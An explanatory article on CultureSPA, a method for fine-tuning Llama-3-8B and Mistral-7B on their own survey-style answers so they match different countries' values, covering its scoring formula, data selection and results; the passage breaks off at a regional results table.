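# CultureSPA: training one language model to answer for many cultures

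## The problem CultureSPA addresses and how its results are scored

CultureSPA, short for Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment, is a method for training a large language model to answer questions about values the way people in a named country tend to answer them. Shaoyang Xu, Yongqi Leng, Linhao Yu and Deyi Xiong of Tianjin University in China posted the first version of the paper, *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, in October 2024 (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024). That version covered one model, Meta's Llama-3-8B. The version published under the same title at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in April 2025 (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model, Mistral-7B, and a check on the quality of the training questions.

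CultureSPA needs no survey answers or local texts from the countries it targets. Such material takes a lot of labour to collect, and for many countries there is little to collect. Xu and colleagues assume that a model has already learned a good deal about different cultures from its original training text and can generate its own training data. The model writes survey-style questions, answers them with and without an assigned culture, and trains on the answers that changed. The process starts from real survey questions, but no real person's answers enter the training set.

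CultureSPA uses supervised fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a working model on pairs of instructions and desired responses. For each pair, the training program measures how probable the model makes the desired response, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise that probability. Llama-3-8B has eight billion weights, and adjusting all of them takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2022, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. The correction to each large table of weights is the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a correction of rank 8 takes 65,536 numbers, less than half a per cent. With LoRA, a single A100 graphics processor was enough to train CultureSPA.

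### Whose answers a model gives by default

Before CultureSPA, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's answers about values were closer to those of English speakers even when it was questioned in other languages. The study gave ChatGPT 18 statements based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values, in six languages and placed its answers on a two-dimensional map of values. In the five languages other than English, ChatGPT's position was on average 0.39 from that of the language's speakers and only 0.10 from that of English speakers.

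Xu and colleagues found a similar tilt in Llama-3-8B. A culture-unaware prompt told the model to answer as a real person with its own values and named no culture. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, its answers averaged 62.29 across 18 countries, with better matches in certain North American and European countries. A culture-aware prompt, which assigned the model a background such as Kenyan or Dutch, raised the average to 66.22. This gain required no training, and it is the main reason to think the model has knowledge of other cultures that its default answers don't use. The tilt remained under the culture-aware prompt, with Canada scoring 73.15 and Kenya 60.09.

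Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, but newer and larger models can also lean toward particular cultural values. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on behalf of users from ten countries. The advice concerned ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage and whether to challenge a manager. Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with answers to a related World Values Survey question from people in the same country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan, where the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers.

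This is decent evidence that the lean persists, though with some qualifications. Germany's gap was 0.68, not far below India's, so the models seem to lean towards individualism itself more than towards the views of any Western public. Nigeria's figure is probably too high, because the study language there was English, so one of the three versions of each dilemma gave the model no hint of Nigeria. The zero point is also unreliable, since it uses, for instance, a country's average view of divorce in place of its view of arranged marriage.

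In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested how much naming the country helps four recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash), using ten survey indicators and 40 countries. With no country named, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's surveyed position on the value map. Answers at the centre of the map would have been only 0.40 away on average, so the default answers leaned in some direction. Naming the country cut the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. Four of the five countries with the largest remaining errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

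Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found that naming a country helped much less. They put 101 survey questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked each to answer as a person from the country, which is close to what CultureSPA's culture-aware prompt does. The answers moved only 0.02 to 0.06 closer to the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the difference comes from the task, since Daryani and colleagues asked for the spread of answers in a whole population, on ten indicators that social scientists have discussed for decades, while Wedgwood and colleagues compared one role-played answer with such a spread. Still, Wedgwood and colleagues used a broader set of questions and a prompt more like CultureSPA's, so a method like CultureSPA could probably still help newer models somewhat, though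 none of these studies tested it on them.

All of these positions are also somewhat unstable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) could place ten of twelve models on a similar map, all in the half that stands for self-expression (tolerance, participation, quality of life), which fits the Western lean. But changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other.

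### Three meanings of pluralism

"Pluralising" could mean several things, and Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model with Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of acceptable opinion, lays out the range of reasonable views in a single answer. A model with steerable pluralism takes on a particular view or set of values when asked. A model with distributional pluralism gives answers that, over many tries, match the spread of opinion in a population, so if 62 per cent of people agree with a statement, the model agrees about 62 per cent of the time.

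CultureSPA is a method for steerable pluralism. The trained model still needs a prompt that names the culture, and it answers with the number of one option. The method does not train a model to reproduce a spread of answers, and a model that did would not score higher for it, although Xu and colleagues present their work as a response to models losing distributional pluralism. The method was not built for questions that don't name a country.

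### The survey, the countries and the use of English

The World Values Survey (WVS) has interviewed national samples in repeated rounds, or waves, since 1981. Xu and colleagues use 260 multiple-choice questions from wave 7, which they date to 2017–2020 and which covers 57 countries. (Some fieldwork ran later: Daryani and colleagues date India's to 2023.) The questions fall into 13 topics of very unequal size:

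| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Social capital, trust and membership of organisations | 49 |
| Social values, attitudes and stereotypes | 45 |
| Political interest and participation | 37 |
| Political culture and regimes | 25 |
| Ethical values and norms | 23 |
| Security | 21 |
| Religious values | 12 |
| Happiness and well-being | 11 |
| Migration | 10 |
| Corruption | 9 |
| Economic values | 6 |
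| Postmaterialist index (economic and security goals against having a say) | 6 |
| Science and technology | 6 |

From the survey's countries Xu and colleagues picked 18, in five groups:

- America: the United States, Canada, Bolivia and Brazil
- Europe: Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Ukraine
- Asia: China, Russia, India and Thailand
- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe
- Oceania: Australia and New Zealand

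The Middle East and North Africa are missing altogether.

Each country counts as one culture, and every question is in English. Many earlier studies used language as a proxy for culture, but Xu and colleagues give two reasons not to. Many cultures can share a language, and one culture can use several. Models also handle some languages much better than others, so a poor score in Thai might only reflect poor Thai. In a preliminary test, Llama 3 matched Chinese survey answers less well in Chinese than in English, which the researchers attribute to the model's weaker Chinese.

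The first reason is sound, although grouping by country is also coarse, since it combines every region and religion of India into one set of answers. The second is less secure. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. In Google's Gemma family, better language skill went with a closer match to survey opinion, but outside English this did not hold for OpenAI's models. Weak Chinese therefore may not fully explain Llama's result. The language of the prompt also has a separate effect. When Jeripity Venkata kept the stated country fixed and switched from English to the local language, Claude's advice became more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. A score from English prompts is therefore a poor guide to how the same model responds to someone who writes in Hindi.

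### How the score works

To score a model against a country, Xu and colleagues take the country's most common answer to each question and compare its option number with the one the model chose. The cultural alignment score is

$$S = \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - r_i)^2}}{\text{max\_distance}}\right) \times 100$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $a_i$ is the country's most common answer to question $i$, and $r_i$ is the model's. The square root is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. A model that gives the country's most common answer every time scores 100.

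Take three questions of the kinds the survey contains, with invented answers:

| Question | Options | Country | Model | Squared miss | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How important is family? | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| How important is God in your life? | 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 81 |
| Can most people be trusted? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The squared misses add up to 10, so the distance is √10, or about 3.16. The largest possible distance on these scales is √91, or about 9.54. The score is (1 − 3.16/9.54) × 100, or about 66.9.

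That calculation takes max_distance to be the distance between two respondents at opposite ends of every scale. Xu and colleagues define it only as "the maximum possible difference between the selected options", which could also mean the largest gap on a single question, here 9. Their results make that second meaning very unlikely, because a score of 66.22 would then require a total distance of about 3, and so an exact match on all but about nine of the 260 questions. It could also mean the largest possible distance from the country's own answers. The example gives the same score under this meaning as under the first, because the invented country's answers are all at the ends of their scales.

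Xu and colleagues say their score follows Wang and colleagues, who measure only the plain distance between two points on their value map. Wang and colleagues don't divide by a maximum or convert the distance to a score out of 100, so the end-to-end reading, though natural, remains an inference. The same uncertainty affects *CAReDiO* (2025), a later work on cultural alignment, which uses the same formula and credits it to a 2024 paper by Xu and others, most likely the CultureSPA preprint.

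On this reading, a model would score 66 if it missed every question by about a third of the length of the scale, so a score of 66 does not mean that the model agrees with the country on 66 per cent of questions. Zero is not a realistic floor either, because a model that answered 5 to every ten-point question could never be more than five steps out, and so couldn't score below 44 on those questions for any country. Countries whose common answers sit mid-scale are also easier to score well on, so it is safer to compare two models on one country than to compare scores for Canada and Kenya.

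The formula counts the steps between two answers without adjusting for the length of the scale. Suppose the model gets everything in the example right except family, where it answers 4 ("not at all important") and the country answers 1 ("very important"). That is a complete reversal, and the score is 68.6. If the model instead misses only on God, answering 7 against the country's 10, the score is also 68.6, though the disagreement is much milder. Reversing only the answer on trust lowers the score least, to 89.5. If each miss were first divided by the length of its scale, the family reversal would score 42.3 and the milder miss on God 80.8.

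Questions with long scales can therefore dominate the score. Missing by the full length of the scale on one ten-point question counts as much as doing so on nine four-point questions or 81 two-point ones. The sample questions that Xu and colleagues print for economics, corruption, science, religion and ethics all use ten points, while those for family, happiness, security and politics use four. A model that improved mainly on religion and ethics could gain more than one that improved on the larger topics of trust and political participation.

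Some questions have options with no order. One asks which aim matters most for the country: economic growth, strong defence, giving people more say, or more beautiful cities and countryside. If the country's answer is growth, a model that picks defence loses 1 and a model that picks beauty loses 9, though neither is obviously closer to growth. The immigration question, as printed, wrongly splits "neither good nor bad" into two options, which turns five steps into six. If the country's answers still use the survey's original five codes, a model that picks "quite good" would match people who said "very good".

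## Building the training set from the model's own answers

Xu and colleagues call CultureSPA's training set activation data, because they think it activates knowledge the model already has. It holds only answers that changed when the prompt named a country, and nobody rates them at any point. (A survey of alignment methods, *RLHF* (2025), describes CultureSPA as reinforcement learning with a separate reward component for each culture. That doesn't match the paper, which uses only supervised fine-tuning.)

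### Writing and filtering the questions

The question pool begins with the 260 World Values Survey questions, which cover 13 topics. To expand it, the researchers give the model the role of a social scientist on the survey's team, name a topic and show five example questions with their answer options. Three of the examples come from the survey, and two are questions the model wrote earlier. The prompt asks for one new question on the topic, clearly different from the examples. This method follows Self-Instruct, a 2023 technique by Yizhong Wang and colleagues in which a model expands 175 starting instructions into a much larger set.

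The loop runs until every topic has 1,000 new questions, 13,000 in all. Each topic therefore makes up about 8 per cent of the generated questions, whereas in the survey economic values makes up about 2 per cent (6 of 260 questions) and trust and organisations 19 per cent. The small topics give the model little to work from. The six survey questions on economic values allow only 20 different sets of three, so each set appears about 50 times on average, and most of the variety has to come from the model's own earlier questions.

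Many of the generated questions could pass for real survey items. One is about whether governments should prioritize migrant workers' integration, their ability to keep their own cultural identity, or both equally.

Xu and colleagues then filtered the questions. They found no overlong questions or unusual numbers of options, but they removed duplicates and questions with two kinds of format error. In the first kind, the options don't fit the question. For instance, one generated question was whether companies that put profit over social responsibility "can always be justified", with only the numbers 1 to 10 as options. In the second kind, the options don't fit each other, as in a scale that labels 5 "very important" and 6 "extremely important" but leaves 2, 3 and 4 blank. The filter removed 153 questions, a little over 1 per cent, and left 12,847.

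This filter is light, and some odd questions got through. One asks how important it is to the respondent that new technology at work should lead to *increased* income inequality. Another, on carbon footprints, is printed without a number beside "strongly disagree", so a model that must reply with a number can't choose that option.

For the NAACL version, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o check 20 questions from each topic, 260 in total:

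| Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The question is complete and coherent | 100% |
| The options are complete and coherent | 99.2% |
| Question and options form a proper multiple-choice question | 96.5% |
| The question belongs to its assigned topic | 91.9% |
| All four | 88.5% |

The most common fault, a question on the wrong topic (8.1 per cent), does little harm because the training examples don't include the topic label. The 3.5 per cent of questions that don't work as multiple choice are a more serious problem, but still a small one. GPT-4o judged only the questions, so we can't tell from its verdict whether the model's answers for Kenya resemble those of Kenyans.

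Another test shows that the method needs very few real survey questions. Xu and colleagues repeated the process starting from one survey question per topic, 13 instead of 260, and kept the amount of training data the same. The trained model's average cultural alignment score was 67.28, compared with 67.29 with the full set and 66.22 with no training. The result also suggests that the generated questions need not be very good, though Xu and colleagues expected lower quality in this version and report no measurement of it. It hints that the questions' exact content matters less than the answers, or than some general habit the model picks up from them.

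### Nineteen answers to each question

The model answers every question 19 times, once with the culture-unaware prompt and once for each country, for a total of 244,093 answers. The two kinds of prompt differ only in the phrase that describes the person. Both ask the model to fill out the World Values Survey honestly according to its own value system and to return only the number of the option it chooses.

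For each country, the selection rule compares the two answers. If $o_i$ is the culture-unaware answer to question $i$ and $o_i^c$ is the answer for country $c$, the rule keeps the question together with $o_i^c$ whenever $o_i \neq o_i^c$. Here is how it would treat two questions, with invented answers:

| Question | No culture named | Country assigned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How willing are you to learn about another culture's customs? | 1 (very willing) | Kenya: 3 (not very willing) | Keep, with 3 as the desired response |
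| How satisfied are you with citizens' chances to take part in political decisions? | 2 (fairly satisfied) | Kenya: 2 (fairly satisfied) | Drop for Kenya |

The training example consists of the culture-aware prompt for Kenya, the question with its options, and the response "3". The 1 in the first row is not used again. The rule applies to each country separately, so the same question can be kept for Kenya but dropped for Canada, and it can appear up to 18 times with different desired responses.

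In the basic version, the model trains on an answer it has already given to the same prompt. This can still change the model, because it may have given 3 a probability of only 40 per cent, and training raises that probability. But the answers contain nothing new to the model, and the researchers only choose which ones to leave out. After thousands of examples in which naming the country changed the answer, the model probably learns to give the country's name more weight in general.

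### How many answers shifted, and where

The 12,847 questions and 18 countries make 231,246 question-country pairs. The rule kept 62,127 of them, or 27 per cent, so the model's answer to a question shifted for about five of the 18 countries on average.

The shifts were most common on religion, security, corruption and economics, and rare on happiness and on the postmaterialist index. Xu and colleagues take the rarity of shifts on happiness to mean that Llama-3-8B has much the same view of happiness for every country. Part of the pattern may come from the answer scales, since an answer can change more easily on a ten-point scale, and the survey's sample questions on religion, corruption and economics use such scales. The sample question on security doesn't fit this explanation because it has only four options, and the generated questions may have used other scales.

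Assigning an Asian or African country changed more answers than assigning one from the Americas, Europe or Oceania, and the United States changed the fewest. The activation data therefore contain more examples for the countries that the untrained model matched worst, which suits the method. The researchers see the small number of changes for the United States as a sign of an internal bias towards American culture. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) similarly treats unchanged answers as a sign that a culture is close to the model's default.

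If an answer stays the same when the model is asked to answer for the United States, it may match how the model portrays Americans without matching how Americans themselves would answer. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate 150 everyday scenarios, with and without naming a society. For three of the four models, the ratings with no society named were closer to the model's own ratings for the United States than to its ratings for any of the other 89 societies. For the fourth, the United States came second. When the researchers compared the ratings with real survey data instead, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th.

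### The case for keeping only shifted answers

Xu and colleagues assume that the shifted answers are the most representative of a culture. They reason that a culture-aware prompt brings out both accurate knowledge and bias. An answer that changes readily with the country is more likely to reflect what the model has learned about that country, while one that stays the same for every country is more likely to come from the model's default leanings.

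The researchers tested this by training the model on three sets of equal size: shifted answers only, unshifted answers only, and a random sample of both. Unshifted answers improved the match only for countries the model already favoured, such as Canada, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and clearly worsened it for Asia and Africa. The random sample, about a quarter of which would have been shifted answers, improved the match across cultures. Shifted answers improved it most, especially for countries the model had matched poorly before.

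This is evidence for the selection rule, since the scores come from comparison with actual survey answers, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation. A model trained only on unshifted answers is trained on thousands of examples in which the country's name makes no difference, so it may learn to ignore the name. Its scores for Kenya would then fall even if all those answers were right for Kenya. Many of them may well be right, because people in most countries agree on some things. The selection rule discards such answers along with the biased ones.

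The untrained model's scores provide a better argument for the assumption. Naming the country raised its average score on the survey questions by about four points. Only shifted answers can change the score, so on balance the shifts on those questions must have moved the model closer to real people. If the same is true of the generated questions, the activation data contain more good shifts than bad ones, at least if larger shifts are given more weight. The number of bad shifts among the 62,127 is unknown.

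The training might also work by making the model exaggerate differences between countries. Eriksson and colleagues found that all four models they tested underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. Llama-3-8B may have a similar fault, since Xu and colleagues report that its culture-aware answers for some unrelated countries were too alike. Training such a model to change its answers more when given a country's name could raise its scores without improving its knowledge of the country. But the models Eriksson and colleagues tested were also poor at ranking societies by how much they approved of a given behaviour, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33 between their estimates and the survey. Exaggerating the differences in those estimates would also enlarge their errors. That study covered everyday norms and mostly asked for estimates rather than role-play, so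 it is only a rough guide to CultureSPA.

### What else can shift an answer

Stereotypes can shift a model's answers just as knowledge can. Zewail (2024), in an open review of the preprint, objected that a shift is not necessarily the "right" shift and asked how the researchers could validate their assumption. The comparison of the three training sets partly addresses this objection, but it was already in the preprint that Zewail reviewed. No step in the published procedure checks any individual shifts against real people's answers.

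*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether naming a country in the prompt brought GPT models closer to that country's surveyed values. Doing the same for every question in CultureSPA would require the survey data that the method is meant to avoid, and nobody has asked real people the generated questions. But Xu and colleagues had survey answers to the 260 original questions, so they could have reported how often the model's shifts on those questions moved toward the survey answers.

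*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, 2026) gives some idea of what a small model gets from a country's name. Wang had Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, a close relative of CultureSPA's main model, answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as people from 30 countries. For Qwen, adding the country to a description that gave only gender, age and birth year raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Giving a wrong country made the answers worse than giving none, so the name does carry real information. But Wang points out that this information could come from surveys, online talk about a country, or stereotypes that happen to be roughly right, and agreement with national averages doesn't show which. A simple average of neighbouring countries, with no language model, predicted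 the real levels much better than Qwen did.

Some shifts in the model's answers may have nothing to do with culture. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (2024), Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues added cultural and non-cultural details to prompts for four models. The answers of every model except GPT-4 varied significantly, even on tests of general knowledge, where culture should be irrelevant. The affected models included Llama 3 and an earlier version of the Mistral model that CultureSPA uses. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) also found that irrelevant details changed answers substantially, sometimes more than demographic details did, although the demographic changes were more systematic. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury write in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that the model's sampling settings can also distort this kind of prompting.

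The sampling settings matter a lot when there is only one answer per prompt. Suppose the model picks option 2 with a probability of 60 per cent and option 3 with 40 per cent, whether or not the prompt names Kenya. An answer with Kenya named and an answer without it will then differ 48 per cent of the time, and the rule will record a shift although the country had no effect. Always taking the most probable answer prevents this, but a tiny change in probability can still flip a near tie. Xu and colleagues don't state which setting they used. Zewail asked whether they had repeated the process, and the NAACL version doesn't describe repeating the answers. For comparison, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) collected up to 20 answers per survey question when the prompt named no culture, and up to 20 when it asked for the values widely shared in a named culture.

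Random shifts can't explain all of the changed answers, because they would occur about equally often for every country, and shifts were rarest for the United States. The American rate would give a rough upper limit on random shifts, since the American prompt involves the same rewording as the others. The paper doesn't report a more direct test, which would be to give the model an irrelevant background, such as a person who owns a bicycle, and count how many answers change.

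The format of the options can also make answers shift in the wrong direction. On scales with only numbers, Wang's models often ranked countries backwards when the numbers ran against the direction of the question, and labelling the two ends of the scale in words largely fixed this. CultureSPA's filter removes at least some unlabelled scales, so this problem is probably limited. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five larger models were sensitive to format more broadly. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the option's text instead of its number, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Both of CultureSPA's prompts use the same format, so the format alone can't create a shift, but it can affect which answers shift and to what.

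The rule also ignores the size of a shift. A move from 5 to 6 on a ten-point question counts as much as a move from 1 to 10, though the small move is much more likely to be noise. Fine-tuning doesn't restore the difference, because it only makes the text of the desired number more probable and treats a near miss as no better than a distant one. The cultural alignment score, by contrast, squares the distance. Xu and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem in the NAACL version, though not in the preprint. They write that the method does not fully use "the extent of inconsistency" and suggest this as an improvement. An easy first experiment would be to keep only shifts of two or more steps on long scales, or only those that recur over several answers.

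### Cross-culture thinking

In a second version of the data, Xu and colleagues add a sentence to the culture-aware prompt, asking the model to think first about how the assigned culture resembles three others and differs from three more. They took the idea from research on communication between cultures, where comparing cultures helps show what is distinctive about each. The model still returns only a number, without writing out any comparison, so the six names can affect the answer only as extra context.

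With this prompt 77,086 answers shifted, or 33 per cent of the pairs, about a quarter more than before. The distribution over topics and countries was similar. The extra shifts may reflect cultural knowledge that the shorter prompt didn't bring out. They may also come partly from the prompt being longer and so further from the culture-unaware one, and the count alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations. It is unclear whether the training examples in this version keep the longer prompt or go back to the short one. If they go back to the short one, the model would be learning to give, without the list of countries, the answers it gave with the list, which is more substantial than learning to repeat itself.

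The researchers print the full list of countries. Some of it is unsurprising: Australia's closest match is New Zealand. Other entries are strange:

| Assigned country | Similar | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Ukraine, Ethiopia, Nigeria | New Zealand, Netherlands, Australia |
| Thailand | Ukraine, China, Bolivia | Australia, Netherlands, New Zealand |
| Bolivia | Zimbabwe, India, Ukraine | New Zealand, Australia, Britain |
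| Brazil | United States, Ukraine, Kenya | India, Zimbabwe, Nigeria |
| China | Russia, Ukraine, Ethiopia | Brazil, New Zealand, Britain |

Ukraine is listed as similar to eight of the other 17 countries, and for Kenya it comes ahead of both African neighbours on the list. Few people would produce such a list from general knowledge. It looks like a ranking by some numerical measure of similarity, but Xu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the similar countries.

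Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers calculate such a measure by applying the cultural alignment score to pairs of countries' real survey answers. The answers from North America, Western Europe and Oceania form one group, and those from the remaining countries form another. Of the 54 "similar" entries, 53 pair countries within the same group, and the exception pairs Brazil with the United States. We can reasonably infer, though not confirm, that the survey answers guided the choice. The model's own answers show roughly the same two groups, so the researchers could also have produced the list from those.

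If they did use the survey, this version of CultureSPA drew on outside data, taken from the same questions later used to test it. The amount would be small, since the list shows which countries resemble each other and not what anyone answered. Still, the basic version has no such list, so it is safer to cite for the claim that a model can do this without real answers from the countries concerned.

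## Training one model or eighteen, and what each scored

Xu and colleagues trained one joint model on all 62,127 examples in the activation data, and 18 per-culture models, each on one country's examples. They trained every model with LoRA on one A100 processor, using the open-source program LLaMA-Factory, and kept the country's name in the prompt of every example.

The country's name matters more to the joint model, because the same question can appear in its training data with different desired answers for different countries, and only the name distinguishes them. A per-culture model for Kenya trains only on Kenyan examples, so it can learn a general change in its answers without using the name.

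### Joint against per-culture training

Earlier work had tried the same two options. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, trained nine culture-specific models and one unified model, using real survey answers to 50 questions and reworded copies of those questions. Xu and colleagues compared the options on the model's own answers, with growing shares of the activation data. These are the average cultural alignment scores for Llama-3-8B:

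| Share of the data | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 65.52 | 66.47 | 66.56 | 66.63 | 67.29 |
| Per-culture models | 66.19 | 65.75 | 66.23 | 66.44 | 66.75 |

The prompt-only baseline, the untrained model given the same prompt, scored 66.22. Per-culture training did not improve on this baseline until it used 80 per cent of the data, and the joint model scored below it when trained on 20 per cent. From 40 per cent upwards, the joint model led by 0.19 to 0.72 points.

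Xu and colleagues suggest that data from many cultures helps the model understand how cultures relate to each other. That is plausible, because only the joint model trains on the contrast between, for example, a Kenyan and a Dutch answer to the same question. But the joint model also trains on far more data. The full set has 62,127 examples, while a per-culture model gets about 3,450 on average. For the same number of passes over the data, the joint model gets 18 times as many weight updates. Much of what the examples teach may also be common to all countries, such as relying more on the country's name.

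The result at 20 per cent doesn't fit either explanation well. The joint model trained on about 12,400 examples, over three times as many as the average per-culture model gets from the full set, but it scored below every per-culture result in the table. Learning from related countries should help most when each country has few examples of its own, and here it didn't help. The differences may be too small to interpret. Doubling the per-culture data from 20 to 40 per cent lowered the score by 0.44, nearly as much as the joint model's final lead of 0.54.

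A fairer test would train a joint model on only 3,450 examples, about 190 from each country. If it still beat the per-culture models, the amount of data couldn't be the reason. If it lost, the result would be harder to interpret, since 190 examples is very little for any one country. One could also give each per-culture model 62,127 examples, but at the rate answers shifted, this would take about 231,000 questions for an average country. To test the idea about relations between cultures directly, one could add either Nigerian and Ethiopian examples or the same number of Dutch and Australian ones to the Kenyan set and compare the results.

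*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares joint and separate training, with mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 500 examples from each of nine countries. On the World Values Survey, joint training matched the spread of real answers more closely in all nine, by 3.6 points on average. On content moderation tasks, such as spotting hate speech in a country's language, it did worse in five of the nine. The amount of data is a possible explanation here too, since the joint model had 4,500 examples and each separate model had 500.

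Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, ran a similar comparison five times with different random seeds. They tested the models on detection tasks in five languages, such as finding spam or abusive language. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on plain survey answers, the joint model had the lower average in four of the five languages, but with an expanded set of about 1,000 examples per culture, it had the higher average in three. They attribute the joint model's lower averages to interference, where training on one culture degrades what the model has learned about another. That may be right, but scores varied a lot between runs. On Arabic hate speech with the expanded data, the joint model led by 8.6 points, but its standard deviation across runs was 14. The detection prompt also didn't name a culture, so a joint model could infer it only from the text. CultureSPA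 always names the culture, which should reduce interference.

One model is easier to develop and deploy than 18, because there is only one to test and maintain. It doesn't save much computing, since both options train on the same 62,127 examples in total. LoRA makes separate models less of a burden, because each country needs only its own small correction and all 18 corrections can share one copy of Llama. At rank 8, they would together add about 7 per cent to the size of the 4,096-by-4,096 tables they correct. Zhang and colleagues built a similar system, in which the model picks the culture that best fits the text and then applies that culture's correction. It picked correctly more than 95 per cent of the time on most tasks. CultureSPA wouldn't need this step, and separate corrections would let someone add a nineteenth country without retraining the rest. Still, one model is simpler, and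 the scores give no strong reason to prefer 18.

### Training against better prompting

The remaining results are for the joint model. Xu and colleagues trained one version on the basic activation data and another on data they collected with cross-culture thinking, the prompt that also names three similar and three different cultures. They tested both versions with four prompts, two of which include survey examples. For each test question, a program finds the five most similar questions on the same topic, measured by overlapping strings of characters, and adds them to the prompt with the target country's real answers. Rochelle Choenni and Ekaterina Shutova proposed this technique in 2024.

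| Prompt at test time | Prompt-only baseline | Trained on basic data | Trained on cross-culture data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-aware | 66.22 | 67.29 | 68.01 |
| Cross-culture thinking | 67.50 | 67.77 | 67.65 |
| Culture-aware, with survey examples | 67.33 | 68.45 | 68.26 |
| Cross-culture thinking, with survey examples | 67.66 | 69.11 | 68.96 |

Each figure is the average of three runs with different random seeds. The researchers don't report how much the runs differed, so it's hard to tell whether gaps of a few tenths of a point are due to chance.

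Training raised the average under every prompt, but not by much. With the culture-aware prompt the gain was 1.07 points for the basic data and 1.79 for the cross-culture data. Naming the country in the first place had added 3.93. In terms of the squared misses that the score is built on, naming the country removed about a fifth of the total, basic training removed about 6 per cent of what was left, and training on cross-culture data about 10 per cent. (These are estimates from the average scores, but they don't depend on how one reads max_distance.)

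A longer prompt did slightly more than basic training. The untrained model scored 67.50 with the cross-culture prompt, while the basic trained model scored 67.29 with the short one. With the cross-culture prompt, training added only 0.27 or 0.15. The 0.15 gain is especially weak because scores fell for ten of the 18 countries, and the average would have fallen too without Nigeria's 4-point rise. Xu and colleagues call the gains from training "orthogonal" to those from better prompting, meaning the two add up. They roughly do when the prompt includes survey examples, where training added between 0.93 and 1.45, but they mostly overlap when the prompt uses cross-culture thinking alone.

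The highest score, 69.11, is the wrong one to cite for a method that needs no outside data, because the model was given five real answers from the target country with every question. Such answers can reveal a lot about the one being predicted, since many of the survey's questions come in series, such as how much confidence people have in the police and then in the courts. Without any training, adding them to the culture-aware prompt raised Bolivia's score by 8.4 points, Thailand's by 7.2, India's by 6.1 and China's by 5.5, far more than training did for those countries under the same prompt. It also lowered the scores of the United States and Australia by more than 5 points each, so the average rose by only 1.1. Some of the gain from training in this setting came from recovering those losses. Basic training brought the United States back up from 64.97 to 69.47, still below the 70.31 it scored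 with no examples and no training.

Without real survey answers in the prompt, the best trained score is 68.01 and the best untrained score is 67.50. So training probably adds about half a point for someone who has no survey answers but is willing to write a good prompt. The trained model reaches its score with the shorter prompt, which doesn't require a list of similar and different cultures for every country.

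Mistral-7B gained much more than Llama. With the culture-aware prompt, its average rose from 61.7 to 65.6 with basic training and to 65.8 with cross-culture data, and all 18 countries improved in both versions. This is the best evidence that the effect isn't specific to Llama. But even after training, Mistral scored below untrained Llama. A quarter of its gain from basic training came from two countries, Britain (58.0 to 67.1) and Germany (61.9 to 70.6). Untrained Mistral's score for Britain looks like an anomaly, since it scored 66.7 for Canada, whose real survey answers are close to Britain's. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing only the tone of a prompt could change Mistral-7B's results a lot, so a different wording might have fixed part of the problem without training. Xu and colleagues report no other prompt for Mistral, so we can't check.

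It is also unclear which model generated the answers Mistral was trained on. The published description of the data mentions only Llama. If Mistral was trained on Llama's answers, some of its gain would come from imitating a model that already matched the survey better. The result is stronger support for the method if Mistral generated its own data.

### Which countries gained

Xu and colleagues write that their method gives "more stable improvements" for underrepresented cultures, particularly African ones. Averaging their country scores by region, with the culture-aware prompt, gives these changes:

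| Region | Llama before training | Llama, basic data | Llama, cross-culture data | Mistral, basic data |
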